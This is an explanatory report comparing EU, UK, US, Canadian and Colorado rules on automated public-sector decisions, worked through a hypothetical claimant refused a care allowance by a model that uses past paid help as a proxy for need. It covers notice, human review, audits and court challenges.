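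Two of these dates moved in 2026. The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August, but the European Parliament and the Council approved a delay in June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the delay took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, but a legal challenge by the company x.AI could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, which led the state to set up a bipartisan legislative committee.

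In Canada, departments with older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the updated directive, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on Canadian AI regulation.

### Whether the decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An official signed Ruth's refusal, so the agency will probably argue that article 22 does not apply. A signature alone does not meet EU guidelines, which require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention*, 2025). The same paper notes that nobody has yet fully defined meaningful intervention, so it is unclear whether spending a few minutes on a file is enough.

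In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a company to argue that it only supplies a score and someone else makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued this after a lender refused a loan to someone SCHUFA had scored. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the borrower might get no explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender did not know how the score worked.

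Ruth's agency calculates its own scores, so her case differs somewhat from the one the Court decided, but the Court's reasoning should help her if officials almost always follow the score. To prove that they do, she would need figures on how often they depart from it, which only the agency has. *When is a decision automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) examines systems used in migration and asylum cases and argues that the EU's legal categories fit poorly where software assists officials without replacing them.

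Even if article 22 applies, a public agency can use the system under a national law that authorises the automated decision and contains suitable safeguards. Because Ruth's file includes health data, the agency also needs either her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The UK used to have the same rule but has reversed it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that organisations may now make solely automated decisions unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must give people information about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and ministers can define that phrase by regulation. Critics say this encourages token involvement. They have a point, because an agency may try to avoid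 the safeguards by having an official glance at each file.

The North American rules leave less room for this argument. Canada's directive applies when a system gives an officer a score and the officer makes the final decision, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The US memorandum covers AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a significant decision, with or without human oversight. Colorado's law covers tools that "materially influence" a decision. Ruth's refusal would probably meet all three tests.

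Some of these rules also leave out fixed formulas. M-25-21 excludes systems that follow only rules written by humans, and the AI Act's definition of AI largely does the same, so neither would have covered Robodebt's averaging of incomes. Canada's directive includes rule-based systems but leaves out those that "automate calculations" or apply straightforward criteria set in law. It would probably cover income averaging, which replaced enquiries that staff used to make, although a department could try to describe the averaging as a mere calculation. Article 22 covers any automated processing of personal data, however simple, so it includes fixed formulas.

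### Notice and reasons

If article 22 covers Ruth's refusal, the GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about the credit-checking firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of the firm's automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which of her data the firm had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the firm claimed that part of the answer was a trade secret, it had to give that part to the regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

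For Ruth, a good explanation might read: "We predicted that you would use 6 hours of paid help a week. The main reasons were your address and how little paid help you have used before. You would have qualified if you had used 12 hours a week last year." She would see at once what was wrong, because she could not have bought help that nobody in her town was selling. The explanation would show the bad metric to the person best placed to recognise it, but it would not entitle her to a different one.

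The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right extends to decisions that a human makes with the system's help, which the GDPR may not cover. But it applies only if the system is classified as high-risk, so it will probably be of little practical use before December 2027. The UK has instead narrowed the right to information about a system's logic, which now covers only decisions that qualify for the four safeguards.

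Canadian departments must tell clients beforehand that an automated system will help make a decision, except at the lowest of four impact levels, and must explain each refusal. Colorado's law also requires organisations to give notice before use, keep records for three years and provide a plain-language explanation, according to Particle's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. M-25-21 is weaker here because its minimum practices don't require telling a person that AI contributed to the decision, and someone who doesn't know this is unlikely to challenge the AI's part in it.

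### What the reviewer has to decide

Ruth now asks for a human to review the decision. *What are the ADM safeguards?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision, from human intervention, which comes afterwards. Intervention must include a review that could change the result.

Suppose one reviewer checks that the agency recorded Ruth's age, diagnosis and address correctly, runs the model again, gets a prediction of 6 hours and confirms the refusal. Another phones Ruth, learns that she cannot dress herself and that no company will come to her town, and awards the allowance. Both reviewers could have changed the decision, and both could call their work a review. The GDPR and the UK Act do not make clear which kind of review Ruth must get. If the agency's rules grant the allowance only when the model predicts at least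 10 hours, the second reviewer may not have the power to award it.

The AI Act is more specific, requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output. Organisations that deploy these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. From December 2027, an agency would therefore find it harder to defend using a reviewer who could only rerun the model, although the Act does not specify how much time a reviewer needs.

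M-25-21 requires agencies to offer "timely human review and a chance to appeal", but only "when appropriate", and lets them extend an existing appeals process to cover AI.

Canada's written rules go furthest. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest impact levels. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still describes this as the rule in November 2026. At the two lower levels the software may decide alone, so whether a human must make the final decision depends on how a department determines the impact level.

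A department scores an automated system's risk by completing a questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, answers about risk add up to a maximum of 169 points, and answers about safeguards to a maximum of 77. A department with at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. Scores from 51 to 75 per cent of the maximum put a system at level III, the lower of the two levels at which a human must decide.

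Suppose the agency's model scores 95 points for risk, which is 56 per cent and so level III. The department then earns 62 of the 77 safeguard points, just over 80 per cent. Its score becomes

95 × 0.85 / 169 = 0.48

That is level II, where the directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision. Good safeguards can justify lighter rules, but here points earned for consultation or data security could remove the one safeguard that might have helped Ruth. Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one, so a department that knows little about its system may get a lower level.

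### Who has to justify the metric

Notice, reasons and review all come after the agency has chosen what to predict. M-25-21, issued by OMB, the White House budget office, is the only one of the six to use the term "target variables". It requires agencies to complete an impact assessment before they deploy a high-impact system and to keep the assessment up to date "using target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes". Agencies must also document whether the data fit the system's intended purpose, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment.

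This could lead a careful reviewer to the fault in Ruth's case, but it does not require the agency to find it. The hours of paid help people use are a real-world outcome, so an agency could predict them accurately and claim to have complied. An agency would have to compare those hours with the need the programme serves only if the memorandum referred to that need. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would unacceptably impede critical operations, although the agency must publish a summary of each waiver.

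The memorandum presumes certain categories to be high-impact, including fraud detection, continued eligibility for benefits and the allocation of care in public insurance. Medicare's test of AI in prior authorisation appears to fall within the last category. The memorandum does not bind private insurers such as UnitedHealth or county governments such as Allegheny County.

The AI Act's rules on data come closer to addressing whether a proxy measures what it is meant to. Developers of high-risk systems will have to set out their assumptions about what the data are "supposed to measure and represent". The company that built Ruth's model would have to write down something like "past use of paid help measures need for help". An auditor who read that would know which assumption to test. But the company would keep it in technical documents for regulators, and Ruth would have no general right to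 read it.

Public bodies that use high-risk systems will have a separate duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights. They must describe the groups affected, the likely harms, the human oversight and what they will do if the harms occur. An honest assessment might mention people in towns without home-help companies. But the list does not require the agency to test the metric against a careful judgement of need.

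In Canada, a department must consult at least one outside expert at levels II and III and publish the review or a summary of it. At level IV it must consult at least two. The department must also test for unintended bias, check that the data are "relevant, accurate, up-to-date", and publish information on how well the system meets the programme's objectives. Publishing this information could expose a bad proxy if the department measured the objective independently. If it counted correct predictions of paid hours as success, it would count Ruth's refusal as a success too.

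The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which preceded the 2025 update, proposed that departments record complaints and human overrides and use them to find and correct faults. If officials in one region kept overriding refusals for people with no local provider, the records would be evidence of a fault in the metric.

The GDPR has no explicit duty of this kind. But in the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice listed "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" among the safeguards that a law authorising automated decisions should contain. Ruth's lawyer could argue that a procedure is inappropriate if it predicts the wrong thing, though a court might read the phrase as covering only the quality of the statistics. Many systems also need a data protection impact assessment, which must cover whether the processing is necessary and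 proportionate to its purpose.

Colorado has moved away from testing in advance. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the 2024 Act's duty of reasonable care and annual impact assessments. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. An organisation can do all of these well while using a metric that nobody has compared with need.

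### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they either restricted decisions made without a human, stressed the human's freedom to disagree, or required the human's input to be meaningful. His argument can be set out in four steps:

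1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and seldom know which is which.
3. The policies therefore provide little protection against a flawed algorithm.
4. They do provide reassurance, so agencies can adopt systems that the public might otherwise reject and can blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

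Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting one. The public would be able to review the agency's case.

The second step is an empirical claim, and later experiments support much of it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2024) asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The participants followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, which weakens the case for laws that rely on a reviewer to notice bias.

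*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. But where people alone outperformed the AI alone, combining the two improved the results. A reviewer is therefore most useful when he or she has relevant information that the system lacks.

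Other experiments have produced results more favourable to human judgement. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that Dutch participants, including civil servants, were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw a risk score in some bail cases and not in others. Seeing the score did not significantly improve the judges' decisions, but following the score alone would generally have produced worse ones. These results support keeping the judge, but they also raise the question of what purpose the score serves.

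Defenders of human oversight reply that most failures come from asking too much of badly supported reviewers. The law firm DLA Piper recommends giving reviewers enough information to challenge an output, a senior colleague they can refer cases to, and a second reviewer when the stakes are high. It also recommends recording and analysing overrides. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for British public bodies, advises them to keep checking that their human review complies with the law as it changes. The screeners in Allegheny County could read the original records and depart from the score, and they caught many scores that were too low.

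Reviewers need time as much as authority. An official who has to clear 60 applications in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has seven and a half minutes for each, which is enough to read Ruth's score but not to discover that her town has no home-help company. With 45 minutes, the official could phone her, but the agency would need six times as many reviewers. It is unlikely to want to pay for them if it bought the system to save on staff.

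The reply shows that good review is possible, and Green's proposal would require agencies to prove that theirs is good. An agency could slip 100 files with deliberately wrong scores into its officials' normal work, hold back the resulting letters, and count how many scores the officials corrected. It could reasonably cite human oversight as a safeguard if they corrected 80, but not if they corrected 15. The test would still miss errors that both the officials and the model make, such as treating past use of services as need, unless it used independent assessments of what the applicants needed. None of the six sets of rules clearly requires a test like this, although the AI Act requires developers to design for the risk that people will rely too much on the output.

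### One refusal or a thousand

Suppose the model has wrongly refused 1,000 people who live in places like Ruth's. If 5 per cent of them ask for a review and reviewers correct 40 per cent of those decisions, 20 people get the allowance and 980 do not. If the reviewers only rerun the model, none of them get it. In either case, the agency does not have to change the metric.

An audit starts from the refusals rather than from the complaints. Say that an auditor draws 100 refusals at random, has experienced assessors visit the applicants, and finds that 20 should have received the allowance. The standard error of that share is

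√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04

so the true share is probably between 12 and 28 per cent. One hundred visits would be enough to establish that the problem is serious. If most of the 20 lived in towns without providers, they would also show its cause.

Canada's directive helps auditors get the access they need. When a department buys proprietary software, the government must keep the right to test it and to let outside parties audit it. In many of the earlier cases, access depended on the vendor's permission or the deploying organisation's goodwill.

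An audit also needs someone with the power to act on it.

| Rules | Who can stop or restrict the system | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Data protection authorities, which can ban the processing, and courts | They examine how the agency handles data, which may not settle whether the metric is sound |
| AI Act | The deploying organisation, which must suspend a system it has reason to think presents a risk; regulators, which can order its withdrawal | Not until December 2027 for systems like Ruth's |
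| UK Act | The data protection regulator and courts | The new provisions do not reach decisions made before 5 February 2026 |
| M-25-21 | The agency itself, which must stop using AI that fails the minimum practices | The agency can grant itself a waiver |
| Canada's directive | The Treasury Board, which can take measures against a department | The measures need not help the person refused |
| Colorado's law | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation | Nobody else can enforce it |

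Stopping a system does not automatically undo its decisions. If Ruth's agency withdrew the model, the 980 refusals would still stand unless a court, a minister or the agency reopened the cases. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the UK regulator opened a consultation on its new guidance in March 2026. The guidance may clarify how good an individual review has to be, but it would not reopen cases in which nobody asked for a review.

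Collective lawsuits can help people affected by automated decisions. In February 2020 a Dutch court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system that combined government records to look for people likely to commit welfare fraud. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two individuals brought the case, and they did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged any particular person. The court objected mainly to the lack of transparency and safeguards. It did not forbid matching records, so a better-drafted law could allow a similar system.

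The threat of a ruling is sometimes enough to stop an automated system. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* recounts how the UK Home Office suspended a tool for sorting visa applications after critics accused it of "entrenched racism" for treating nationality as a risk factor. Such a suspension takes effect quickly, but it leaves no judgment for other people to rely on. The Australian government's concession over Robodebt similarly ended a test case without a trial. Class actions can also settle before the claimants learn what the organisation knew, as the first one over Robodebt did.

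An American case shows that a court can examine the measurement itself. In K.W. v. Armstrong, adults with developmental disabilities brought a class action against Idaho over the formula that set their Medicaid care budgets. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. The ruling covered people who had never appealed. A similar ruling would help Ruth and the 999 others. The agency would have to defend using past paid help to measure need, and none of these people would first have to work out why the model had given them a low score.
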